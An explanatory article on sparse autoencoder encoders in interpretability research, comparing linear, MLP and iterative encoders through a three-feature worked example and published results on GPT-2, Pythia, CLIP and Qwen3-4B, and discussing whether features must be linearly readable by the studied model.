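# Deeper sparse autoencoder encoders, and whether features should be linearly readable by the model

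## What does a sparse autoencoder's encoder do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network to split those activations into parts, called features, that a person can interpret. The encoder turns the activations into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then adds up the features, each scaled by its strength, and the sum should be close to the original activations.

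Most SAEs have a simple encoder, one linear map followed by a threshold. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes existing encoders as near-linear, with the sparsifying step as their only nonlinearity. More elaborate encoders can find better feature strengths for the same input. Researchers disagree about whether that is an improvement, because the studied network may be unable to compute those better strengths itself. The disagreement depends on what exactly a simple encoder gets wrong, which an example with three arrows in a plane can show.

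### Features, directions and superposition

At a given layer, for a given token of text or patch of an image, a network holds a list of d numbers. That list is the activation vector, x. A single entry of it often has no clear meaning: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. SAEs rest on the idea that the meaningful units are directions instead. Each feature (say, that the text is in Korean) has a direction dᵢ in the d-dimensional space and a strength zᵢ on the current input, and the activation vector is the weighted sum

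x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The strengths together form the code, z. If there were no more features than dimensions, all the directions could be orthogonal, and the inner product of x with a feature's direction would give that feature's strength. But networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks with a ReLU at the output (a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged). When features were rarely active, the networks learned directions that were not orthogonal and so stored more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that an active feature adds error to the inner products for other features because their directions overlap.

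The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Take three directions of length 1, standing 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

A feature's strength is never negative, and at most two features are active at once. The features form an equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues identify as the best way to store three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane.

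Recovering z from x means finding three strengths from two numbers. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves x unchanged, and infinitely many codes fit any given x. The rule that at most two features are active removes the ambiguity, because only one of these codes has at least one strength at zero and none below zero. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, relies on sparsity in the same way. Bricken and colleagues treat this problem as central to the method and note that its exact form is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for the general case is known.

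### The dictionary, the decoder and the loss

In practice nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE learns a set of m of them, its dictionary, from a very large sample of activation vectors. With the directions as the columns of a matrix D, the decoder is linear:

x̂ = Dz + c,

where x̂ is the reconstruction and c a constant offset. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, went up to about 34 million directions for Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the company Anthropic. Fewer than 300 entries of the code were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. Each entry of the code is a latent, and the average number of latents active per input is the L0.

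Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make a loss small. Templeton and colleagues use

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty multiplies each zᵢ by the length of its direction because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every latent and lengthening every direction to match.

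The loss includes the activation vector x and its reconstruction, but not what the later layers of the studied network do with x. Bricken and colleagues deliberately left this out so that they could later use a feature's effects on the network's output as an independent check.

### Three ways to compute the code

The decoder is nearly always linear, so the designs differ in how they get from x to z. The standard encoder is

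z = σ(Wx + β),

where W is a matrix with one row per latent, β is a list of biases and σ is a threshold function. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) lists the main choices of σ in current use. ReLU keeps every positive number. JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold that the SAE learns for that latent. TopK keeps the k largest numbers for each input, and there are variants of it such as BatchTopK. In all of them a latent starts as a single inner product between x and a row of W.

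Suppose the SAE has learned the three directions in the plane correctly and uses d₁ as the encoder row for feature 1. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the inner product is 1, which is correct. If feature 2 is also active at strength 1, the inner product falls to 0.5, because d₂ points partly away from d₁ and feature 2 therefore subtracts half its strength. If feature 1 is at 0.4 and feature 2 is at 1, the inner product is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The ReLU turns that into zero, so the encoder misses feature 1.

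The ReLU does help in simpler cases. When feature 2 is active alone at strength 1, it gives −0.5 on d₁, and the ReLU correctly returns zero. Elhage and colleagues observed that negative interference is harmless when only one feature is active, so it becomes a problem only when two or more are active together.

The standard encoder would still fail with any other row w in place of d₁ and any bias β. When only feature 1 is active, the output must equal its strength at every level above the threshold, so w·d₁ = 1 and β = 0. Switching on feature 2 must not change the output, so w·d₂ = 0, and likewise w·d₃ = 0. But the three directions sum to zero, so their inner products with w must also sum to zero. These sum to 1, so no such w exists. The same argument applies to JumpReLU and TopK, since both set some readings to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

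ReLU and JumpReLU cannot even reliably detect whether feature 1 is present. The activation vectors that contain feature 1 fill a 240-degree wedge, but a threshold on one linear reading can only divide the plane along a straight line. With d₁ as the row and no bias, the encoder misses feature 1 whenever its strength is less than half that of its companion. A bias of 0.2 would raise the reading from −0.1 to 0.1 and detect feature 1, but then feature 2 alone at strength 0.2 would also activate latent 1. TopK does a little better, because with k = 2 it selects the right pair of latents, the third reading being lower still at −0.7. But the value for feature 1 remains −0.1, and the ReLU that usually follows the selection sets it to zero.

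An MLP encoder (for multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network) puts at least one hidden layer between x and the code:

z = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + β₁) + β₂).

For the three directions, one hidden layer is enough to get feature 1 exactly right. Writing x₁ and x₂ for the two coordinates of x, the formula is

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + |x₂|/√3).

If feature 3 is inactive, x₁ equals z₁ − z₂/2 and |x₂|/√3 equals z₂/2, so the sum is z₁. By symmetry, the sum is also z₁ if feature 2 is inactive. If feature 1 is inactive, the sum is minus the smaller of z₂ and z₃, so the ReLU returns zero. The results for the cases above are as follows.

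| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | x | Inner product with d₁ | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4, 1, 0 | (−0.1, 0.87) | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1, 0 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |

The encoder needs the hidden layer to compute the absolute value. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x₂), another computes ReLU(−x₂), and their sum is |x₂|. Two more units carry x₁ through. Equivalently, the formula takes the larger of two linear readings, x₁ + x₂/√3 and x₁ − x₂/√3. The first is exact when feature 3 is inactive, and the second is exact when feature 2 is inactive. The hidden layer lets the encoder switch between them according to which other feature is present, which a single fixed row cannot do.

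An iterative encoder arrives at the code by repeated correction. It computes what the current code leaves unexplained, r = x − Dz (dropping the offset c), and then updates

z ← TopKReLU(z + ηDᵀr),

where η is a step size, Dᵀr holds the inner product of r with every direction, and TopKReLU keeps the k largest entries and sets any negative ones among them to zero. This version is iterative hard thresholding. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) starts it from the output of a TopK encoder, so that with no correction steps it simply is that encoder.

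In the missed case, the true strengths are 0.4, 1 and 0, but a TopK encoder with the directions themselves as its rows gives 0, 0.8 and 0. Subtracting 0.8d₂ from x removes most of feature 2, which was hiding feature 1, and leaves a remainder that points partly along d₁. With η = 1, the first correction raises feature 1 to 0.3, the second raises feature 2 to 0.95, and the third raises feature 1 to 0.375. Further corrections bring the code closer to the true strengths.

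Other iterative encoders use different updates. ISTA and its faster variant FISTA shrink all entries a little at each step instead of keeping a fixed number of them, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Matching pursuit adds one direction at a time, choosing the one that best fits the remainder. In 2010, Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed learning the matrices in the update and running only a few steps, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses this design with five steps. Such a learned solver is itself a deep network, so MLP and iterative encoders are not sharply distinct.

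### The amortization gap

Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimization problem for every activation vector. An SAE instead trains one encoder and uses it for all of them, which spreads the work of optimization over the whole dataset. Statisticians call this amortization. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) write in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the encoder replaces repeated optimization with a single pass but may return a suboptimal code. The amortization gap is how much worse that code is than the best sparse code for the same input and dictionary. In the missed case, the simple encoder returns 0, 0.8 and 0, which leaves about 16 per cent of the squared length of x unexplained, whereas the best code leaves none.

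The definition specifies the "same dictionary" because a poor code can come from a poor encoder or from poor directions, and a better encoder fixes only the encoder problem. To tell the two apart, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) freezes the dictionary of a trained SAE and replaces its encoder with FISTA. In experiments with artificial data, where the true features are known, researchers often score the result by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They match each learned feature to a true one and average the correlations, so an MCC of 1 means perfect recovery.

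The contradiction in the plane is a special case of a general theorem. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard encoder always has a nonzero gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, even where compressed sensing guarantees that a solution exists. An encoder can recover every pair of features exactly only if no feature interferes with any other, so the matrix that maps true strengths to readings must be diagonal, with rank equal to the number of features. But the readings are computed from the activation vector, so the rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

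The theorem applies only to exact recovery of every possible sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-layer encoders, with weights close to the true dictionary, succeed with high probability on randomly drawn codes. The gap always exists, but its size on real activations has to be measured.

### One direction to write, another to read

So far "the features are linear" could mean either of two things. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate them. Linear representation is a claim about how the network builds the activation vector: x = Az, where the columns of A are the features' directions. Linear accessibility is a claim about getting the strengths back out. It requires for each feature a probe vector bᵢ such that

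|bᵢ·x − zᵢ| < ε

for every input in some stated set, usually all inputs with at most k active features. Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as something that comes with linear representation, on the grounds that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature that lies along a direction.

In the plane, linear representation holds exactly by construction, but linear accessibility is poor for any probe. Let g = b₁·d₁. When features 2 and 3 are both at strength 1, x equals −d₁, so the reading is −g where the truth is 0. When feature 1 and one of the others are both at strength 1, the reading falls short of 1 by 1 − g/2 on average over the two cases. Making g smaller reduces the first error but increases the second, and the best compromise, g = 2/3, still leaves an error of 2/3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Linear reading works much better in larger spaces, though Garg and colleagues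 prove that it always needs more dimensions than unrestricted decoding as the number of active features grows.

The inequality also doesn't require bᵢ to equal dᵢ. If we remove feature 3 from the plane and keep the other two where they are, reading feature 1 along d₁ still picks up interference from feature 2. Reading it along b₁ = (1, 1/√3) avoids this interference because b₁ is orthogonal to d₂, and since b₁·d₁ = 1, the reading is exactly z₁. The right direction for reading feature 1 is therefore 30 degrees away from d₁, the direction along which the network writes it. Garg and colleagues draw the same situation with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. For a clean reading, a feature's probe vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' writing directions, but two writing directions can be quite close together.

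They push this to an extreme, constructing sets of features in which each one's writing and reading directions are almost perpendicular and yet every strength is readable within ε. Such arrangements need long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the error is small, the two directions are forced together. (In the plane, b₁ has length 1.15.)

In an SAE, the columns of D are write directions and the rows of W are read directions. After training, the two often differ for the same latent, and Garg and colleagues remark that this has caused confusion about which is the feature's "true" direction. On their account, a feature has both. Changing the network's behaviour by adding a feature to x requires the column, while measuring the feature requires the row.

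Like one latent of a standard encoder, a neuron in the next layer of the studied network takes one inner product with x, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity. With weights d₁, it outputs 0.5 in one case where the exact strength of feature 1 is 1, and 0 in another where the exact strength is 0.4. An encoder with a hidden layer returns 1 and 0.4. Reconstruction error will always favour the encoder with a hidden layer, because no term in the loss refers to the later layers. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless chose the standard encoder, partly out of concern that stronger methods could recover features "which the model itself cannot access". This leaves open whether, when feature 1 is at 0.4 and feature 2 is at 1, the true value of feature 1 is the 0.4 that went into the activation vector or the zero that a single neuron in the next layer would get from it.

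## How much does an MLP encoder improve the result?

Knowing which of the two values is true matters in practice only if a deeper encoder does much better on real activations. O'Neill and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing MLP encoders against standard ones on artificial data with known true codes and then on GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

Their theorem gives a reason to expect some gain from an MLP encoder. A standard encoder cannot return every sparse code, because its readings span no more dimensions than the activation vector has. A hidden layer avoids this limit because the effects of two features on its output need not be additive. Experiments are needed to measure the gain and to check whether training achieves it.

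### Tests on artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues generated activation vectors from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 features active at a time. They then varied how much the encoders had to learn.

Each encoder was trained to predict the true codes from the activation vectors, without also learning a dictionary, so the experiment tested only encoder capacity. Wider hidden layers did better, and an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 MCC higher than the standard encoder. That MLP is large for the task, with 24,576 weights compared with the standard encoder's 128.

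Given the true dictionary but not the codes, the encoders learned by reconstructing the activation vectors. The MLPs again did better, with an MCC nearly 10 per cent higher. In this setting, MLPs with 32 hidden units eventually did about as well as those with 256.

When neither was supplied, the MLP lost almost all of its lead, and its codes were only slightly more accurate than the standard encoder's. Neither is available to anyone training an SAE on a real network. O'Neill and colleagues ran each method five times on 2,048 activation vectors, half for training and half for testing. When they varied the numbers of features, dimensions and active features, the two encoders stayed roughly level, with the MLP a little ahead as the number of dimensions grew.

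The MLP did learn better directions in this last test. O'Neill and colleagues also computed an MCC for the dictionary, and the MLP's was about 10 per cent higher than the standard encoder's. They don't explain why better directions didn't produce better codes. The training set may have been too small, with only 1,024 vectors for 100,000 training steps. The remaining errors in the directions may also have mattered more than the encoder did, because if a direction is wrong, a better encoder just computes the strength of the wrong feature more accurately. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, which shares an author with the earlier work, suggests this second explanation. It found that the directions SAEs learned on artificial data were often badly wrong, and that computing the strengths for those directions more accurately hardly helped.

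O'Neill and colleagues ran two further experiments to check whether the small scale or the simple data had produced these results. The first was larger, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, 20 active at a time, and 500,000 activation vectors. They ran it only with the true codes supplied, and the MLP's lead was slightly bigger than before. They suggest that more features leave more room for interference. In the second experiment, a few features were common and strong and the rest were rare, which is probably closer to real networks. When the codes and dictionary were both unknown, every method did worse on this data (an MCC of 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.7 to 0.8), but their ranking stayed the same.

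The MCCs can be compared only within a condition. The MLPs reached about 0.6 when trained on the true codes, lower than the 0.7 to 0.8 that O'Neill and colleagues report for methods that had to learn everything. Training on the true codes should not lower the MCC, so something else about the set-up must differ between the conditions.

A hidden layer also takes more computation to train, and O'Neill and colleagues plotted accuracy against total arithmetic operations as well as training steps. MLPs of every width overtook the standard encoder's final accuracy after about the same amount of computation, which in the larger experiment was around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. A modern data-centre GPU can perform that many in seconds. The standard encoder is the better choice only if computation is very limited, at least when the true codes are available to train on.

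### The test on GPT-2 Small

For the test on a real network, O'Neill and colleagues took activation vectors from the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and it has 768 dimensions in this model. They trained one SAE with a standard ReLU encoder and another with an MLP encoder, both with 16,896 latents and on 406 million tokens of web text. They also trained an iterative encoder, which reconstructed the activations less accurately than either, though they say they had not optimised it for an experiment of this size.

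| | Standard encoder | MLP encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | none | 8,448 |
| Encoder weights | 13 million | 149 million |
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% |
| Median interpretability score (F1) | about 0.6 | 0.83 |

Multiplying the layer widths gives 768 × 16,896 weights for the standard encoder and (768 × 8,448) + (8,448 × 16,896) for the MLP.

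The MLP encoder reduced reconstruction error by about 10 per cent while using 13 per cent fewer latents per token. An SAE that uses fewer latents normally reconstructs less accurately, so improving both is a real gain. The MLP encoder achieved this even with a smaller working dictionary, since about 3,700 of its latents were dead (they never activated), roughly twice as many as with the standard encoder.

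But the MLP version used far more weights and computation. It has about 162 million weights, counting both encoder and decoder, compared with 26 million for the standard version. By O'Neill and colleagues' formulas, it also takes about six times as many operations per token. A standard SAE with 162 million weights could have had about 105,600 latents instead of 16,896. They did not train one of that size, so we don't know whether the extra weights were better used for a hidden layer than for a larger dictionary.

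The baseline was also weak, because its sparsity penalty leads training to set the strengths of active latents too low. TopK and JumpReLU encoders largely avoid this, so some of the improvement may be available without a hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues discuss both encoders but leave a comparison with them to future work. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, 2026) replaced the fixed threshold function of trained SAEs with a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients are learned. The change added 20 numbers to each SAE. After some further training, it improved reconstruction at the same L0 on three language models, whether the original SAE used ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK.

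A better encoder may also bring little improvement once the dictionary is fixed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares one trained SAE's encoder with a method that picks all its latents in one step, much as the encoder does, and then calculates the best strengths for them. The SAE is of an unusual type in which each latent connects to only a few entries of the activation vector. The method chose about 82 per cent of the same latents as the encoder, and its relative error was 0.024 lower. The true amortization gap could be larger, because picking every latent in one step does not always give the best selection.

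A lower reconstruction error also doesn't mean that the latents match the network's features more closely. On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the SAE that recovered the true features best was a Matryoshka SAE, which learns several nested dictionaries, and it was poor at reconstruction. The true features of GPT-2 are unknown, so O'Neill and colleagues used a measure of interpretability instead.

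### What the interpretability score measures

The score comes from a test that uses two copies of GPT-4o, another OpenAI language model. O'Neill and colleagues picked 500 latents at random from each SAE. For each latent, they showed the first copy the ten tokens, in context, that most strongly activated the latent, and the output tokens that the latent's direction makes most and least likely. The first copy then wrote a short explanation. The second copy had to use that explanation to tell apart new examples, at least five in which the latent was active and five in which it was not.

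The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the second copy's precision (the fraction of the examples it marked as active that really were) and its recall (the fraction of the active examples it found). A perfect scorer gets 1. With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, a scorer that ignores the explanation and marks everything as active has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The standard encoder's median is about 0.6, so for at least half of its latents, the second copy would have scored higher by marking everything as active. The MLP encoder's median of 0.83 is well above 0.67, but part of its lead may be because the standard encoder was poorly trained or its latents were poorly explained.

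O'Neill and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the encoders on a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of scores differ. They give a test statistic of 1,856, but with three groups of 500 scores it cannot exceed 1,499, so either the value or the number of scores is wrong. The gap between the medians is large enough that the error probably doesn't change the conclusion about these particular SAEs. They also trained only one SAE of each kind, which is a more serious limitation. Scoring more latents from the same two SAEs cannot show whether another MLP encoder, trained from a different random start, would do as well.

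Some kinds of latent also get high scores more easily than others. In the examples that O'Neill and colleagues print, one MLP latent activates on the word "than" in comparisons and another on "to" before a verb of purpose. One of the standard encoder's latents activates on "first" in the phrase "first come, first served". All three score 0.9 or above, but "than" is an easy case. If the inactive examples are random pieces of text, few of them will contain the word in a marked position, so an explanation that left out comparisons would score almost as well. A developer of similar scoring software at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, suspected that random inactive examples lead to explanations that name only a token when the latent depends on its context. The developer proposed using inactive examples that are close in meaning to the active ones.

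The explanations are based on each latent's strongest activations, but a latent with a clear meaning at those activations can respond to a mixture of unrelated things at weaker ones. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend sampling from the whole range. The scores also exclude dead latents, which have no activations to explain, and a larger share of the MLP's latents were dead.

Even a perfect F1 score would not show that GPT-2 uses the latent. An encoder with a hidden layer could compute a combination of features that no later layer responds to, and the latent would still get an F1 of 1 if that combination were easy to describe. The output tokens shown to the first copy don't rule this out, because they come from multiplying the latent's direction by the model's final output matrix, which skips the layers in between. The second copy is judged only on its predictions of when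 the latent activates. Testing whether the model uses a latent requires changing the latent's strength and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected, which O'Neill and colleagues did not do.

They nevertheless conclude that their results "refute the assumption that simpler encoders are necessary for maintaining interpretability". If interpretability means that a latent's activations can be described in words, the conclusion is reasonable, because one MLP encoder with easily described latents shows that a hidden layer does not have to make them obscure. But Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because they were worried about features that the model cannot access, and F1 scores do not measure whether the model can access a feature. O'Neill and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the discussion, where they write that the MLP's higher score "requires investigation",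 and they have no explanation for it. Their evidence from a real network comes from one layer of one small model.

### Later work on deep encoders

Abraham (2025) independently reached a similar result in the LessWrong post *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*. His deep SAEs have hidden layers on both sides of the code, so the decoder is nonlinear as well. He trained three SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small: a standard one, one with a single hidden layer on each side, and one with two on each side. Each had 24,576 latents, of which 128 were active per token. All three got similar automated interpretability scores, and the deep ones scored slightly higher on one of the two tests. In a separate experiment with fewer latents, the SAE with one hidden layer on each side reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE at the same sparsity.

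This supports the claim that deep SAEs can have describable latents, but it provides little evidence about MLP encoders in particular, because the decoder changed too. Abraham had tried adding hidden layers to the encoder alone but stopped early on, partly because dead latents responded differently to changes in training. Dead latents became more common with depth in the SAEs he reported, so he did not claim that the deep ones were more interpretable. He also notes that a fair comparison would hold the total parameter count constant.

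The dead latents may be a training problem with a practical fix. In the comments, the EleutherAI developer recommended different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training. Abraham replied that a small extra penalty on the encoder's readings had almost eliminated dead latents in his newer runs. The developer had also tried stacking sparse layers on a much smaller language model, where going from one layer to five improved results about as much as making the SAE five times wider and activating five times as many latents. This is a reason to take seriously the lack of a GPT-2 comparison with a larger standard SAE, the obvious alternative to a deeper one.

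Another commenter pointed out a drawback that none of the scores in these experiments measure. Researchers use SAEs to trace how one part of a network affects another. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier layers, and a standard encoder's reading for a latent is the sum of its readings for each contribution, so researchers can see which earlier layer activated the latent. This breakdown no longer works with a hidden layer, because the effect of one contribution depends on the others. Abraham accepted the point and suggested that giving up this kind of analysis might be worthwhile if the latents became more meaningful. An MLP encoder with a linear decoder gives up less than his design does, since each latent still has a single direction for steering the model.

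*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to a test against a modern baseline. Its five-step encoder can be seen as a five-layer network with the same weights in every layer. On activations from Pythia-160M, a language model somewhat larger than GPT-2 Small, its reconstruction error was 0.148, compared with 0.166 for a TopK SAE with the same number of latents and sparsity. This 11 per cent reduction is close to what O'Neill and colleagues found. On a vision model, DINOv2, the error fell by 12 per cent. These encoders also had many more weights than the TopK ones, because an extra matrix connects every latent to every other. With 4,096 latents, this matrix adds about 17 million weights to an encoder of 3 million.

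Unlike in the GPT-2 test, the researchers also measured how well Pythia predicted text when the reconstructions replaced its original activations. Its loss was 3.906 with the five-step encoder and 3.974 with the TopK encoder (lower is better), so the later layers did benefit from some of what the deeper encoder preserved. The loss measures the reconstruction as a whole, so individual latents could still represent things the model never reads. The two encoders scored almost the same, 0.908 and 0.909, on a test of how well small sets of latents identify known concepts.

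The deeper encoder was also less reproducible than a one-layer encoder of the same design. The researchers retrained each SAE from a different random start and matched up the latents. The overlap between the sets of active latents was 0.375 for the five-step encoder and 0.526 for the one-layer version, where 1 means identical sets. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training the deeper encoder, not to a limit on what it can represent. Whatever the cause, this is a drawback for someone who wants to know which features a network has, because two runs on the same activations agree less.

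Nobody appears to have published a comparison between an MLP encoder and a standard one on a model larger than GPT-2 Small. The large comparisons of SAEs leave MLP encoders out. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, covers 90 SAEs trained on three language models, all with variants of the one-layer encoder. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), published more than a year and a half after O'Neill and colleagues first posted their results, still uses the standard encoder.

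## Do iterative encoders do better, and what limits them?

Researchers have tried iterative encoders on a wider range of networks than MLP encoders, including several vision models and a language model with four billion parameters. An iterative encoder can reuse the dictionary at every step, so it needs few weights of its own. Comparing it with a standard encoder is therefore fairer than the GPT-2 test, in which the MLP encoder had eleven times as many weights as the standard one. But an iterative encoder needs more computation, because it compares what is still unexplained with the whole dictionary at each step.

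### Picking one feature at a time

Matching pursuit is a signal-processing algorithm from 1993. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned it into an SAE encoder, MP-SAE. It begins with an empty code and a remainder r equal to the activation vector (less a learned offset). Each step reads every feature from the remainder, keeps only the strongest, and subtracts its contribution:

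j = the latent with the largest dⱼ·r

zⱼ ← zⱼ + dⱼ·r

r ← r − (dⱼ·r)dⱼ

All directions have length 1. The encoder repeats this for a fixed number of steps, so the code has at most that many active latents.

In the two-dimensional example that the standard encoder missed, where the true strengths are 0.4, 1 and 0, matching pursuit first gives feature 2 a strength of 0.8. Feature 1 then has the strongest reading from the remainder, at 0.3. After that, the codes are the same as with iterative hard thresholding.

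Each reading is linear in the remainder, but the remainder depends on which directions the encoder has already picked, so from the second step on the readings are nonlinear functions of x. Costa and colleagues conclude that MP-SAE can recover features that no single linear reading of x could, even when x is a weighted sum of directions.

The method can overestimate a feature's strength. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives an example with two features of strengths α₁ and α₂ whose directions have inner product ρ. If the encoder picks feature 1 first, it assigns a strength of α₁ + α₂ρ, which is too high when ρ is positive because it includes part of feature 2. Later steps don't lower it, because each one selects the direction with the largest positive inner product. A direction picked by mistake also stays in the code.

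### Hierarchies and shared features

Costa and colleagues designed MP-SAE with hierarchical concepts in mind, such as "animal" and "dog". Earlier work had suggested that networks represent a general concept and its subtypes along orthogonal directions, while concepts at the same level may overlap. Costa and colleagues call this conditional orthogonality, meaning that dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever features i and j belong to different levels. Matching pursuit suits this structure because the remainder after each step is exactly orthogonal to the direction just used.

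They tested MP-SAE on artificial data with 20 features in a two-level tree of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When features at the same level overlapped little, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, in which the direction for a child merges with its parent's. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but introduced false negative correlations between siblings. Only MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the structure within them. Its results also worsened as the overlap within levels increased, and at the highest overlaps it kept the levels separate but recovered the structure within them less well.

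The scores in this test compare the learned directions with the true ones, so they measure the dictionary, not the codes. The standard SAEs failed because training gave them the wrong directions, which doesn't show that hierarchical features are hard to read linearly. If a parent's direction is orthogonal to its child's, a linear reading of the parent picks up no interference from the child.

Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on the final layers of four vision models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a plain vision transformer. Each dictionary had 25 times as many directions as its layer had dimensions. At equal sparsity, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs on every model. Running MP-SAE for more steps after training can reduce its reconstruction error and never increases it, whereas TopK SAEs often got worse when the researchers changed k from its training value.

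MP-SAE's dictionary had more overlap between directions overall than those of standard SAEs, but the directions that MP-SAE used together on a given input overlapped less. A standard encoder computes all features at once, so it works best when all the directions are nearly orthogonal. Matching pursuit can handle more overlap because it subtracts each feature it finds before looking for the next.

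The experiment that bears most directly on linear accessibility used models such as CLIP, which map images and captions into a common space. SAEs trained on both kinds of input often learn separate latents for each, even for the same concept. Costa and colleagues measured this by dividing a latent's average activation on images by the sum of its averages on images and captions, which gives a score from 0 (responds only to text) to 1 (responds only to images). Most latents in standard SAEs scored near 0 or 1, while many in MP-SAE scored in between. The researchers suggest that MP-SAE's first steps remove what is specific to images or to text, leaving mainly what the two share.

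This is weaker evidence than it seems for Costa and colleagues' claim that useful features need not be linearly accessible. If a single direction separated images from captions, a linear probe orthogonal to that direction could read the shared features without any subtraction. Costa and colleagues compare one step of MP-SAE to earlier work that bridged the gap between images and captions with a learned translation. A latent can also get a middling score by responding to unrelated things in images and captions. Establishing the claim would require showing that the best linear probe cannot read a feature that MP-SAE finds.

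The MP-SAE paper presents its better reconstructions only as indirect evidence that MP-SAE captures features that linear encoders miss. More accurate strengths for ordinary features would also improve reconstruction. The paper does not present MP-SAE as a superior design, and it predicts poor performance where features have no hierarchy or are heavily entangled.

### Correcting every latent at once

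Enrico Vompa's *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* uses iterative hard thresholding in its encoder, IHT-SAE. Each step corrects all the latents' strengths together and then keeps the k largest, so a latent wrongly included at one step can drop out at the next. The number of steps doesn't depend on the number of active latents, whereas matching pursuit needs at least one step for each. The corrections reuse the dictionary, so the only new parameters are the step sizes, one for each step.

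Vompa compared the encoders on layer 5 of CLIP, using photographs of pets, and on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, a language model, using simple stories. Every SAE had 32 active latents per input and four times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. He trained each kind from three random starts. He measured the share of variance explained and how much the studied model's cross-entropy loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. This loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answer, so a smaller increase means the reconstruction better preserves the model's behaviour.

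| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 steps | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both iterative encoders clearly helped. Sixteen steps of IHT-SAE reduced the unexplained variance by about a fifth and the added loss by more than half. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first four steps, which matters because each step takes about as much computation as a full pass through the TopK SAE. MP-SAE did slightly better, and its 32 steps took the same amount of computation as IHT-SAE's 16.

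On Qwen3-4B, four steps of IHT-SAE changed the added loss by no more than the variation between runs, while 16 steps raised it by about a third. MP-SAE reduced it by more than half. Variance explained was almost the same for all five encoders, despite these differences in added loss.

Vompa attributes the contrast to how feature strengths are distributed. Qwen's activations contain a few extremely strong features and many weak ones, while CLIP's feature strengths are more even. According to existing theory, a close relative of matching pursuit works better when strengths fall off steeply, with each at most some fixed fraction of the next largest above it. The encoder can then remove the strongest features first without distorting the weak ones.

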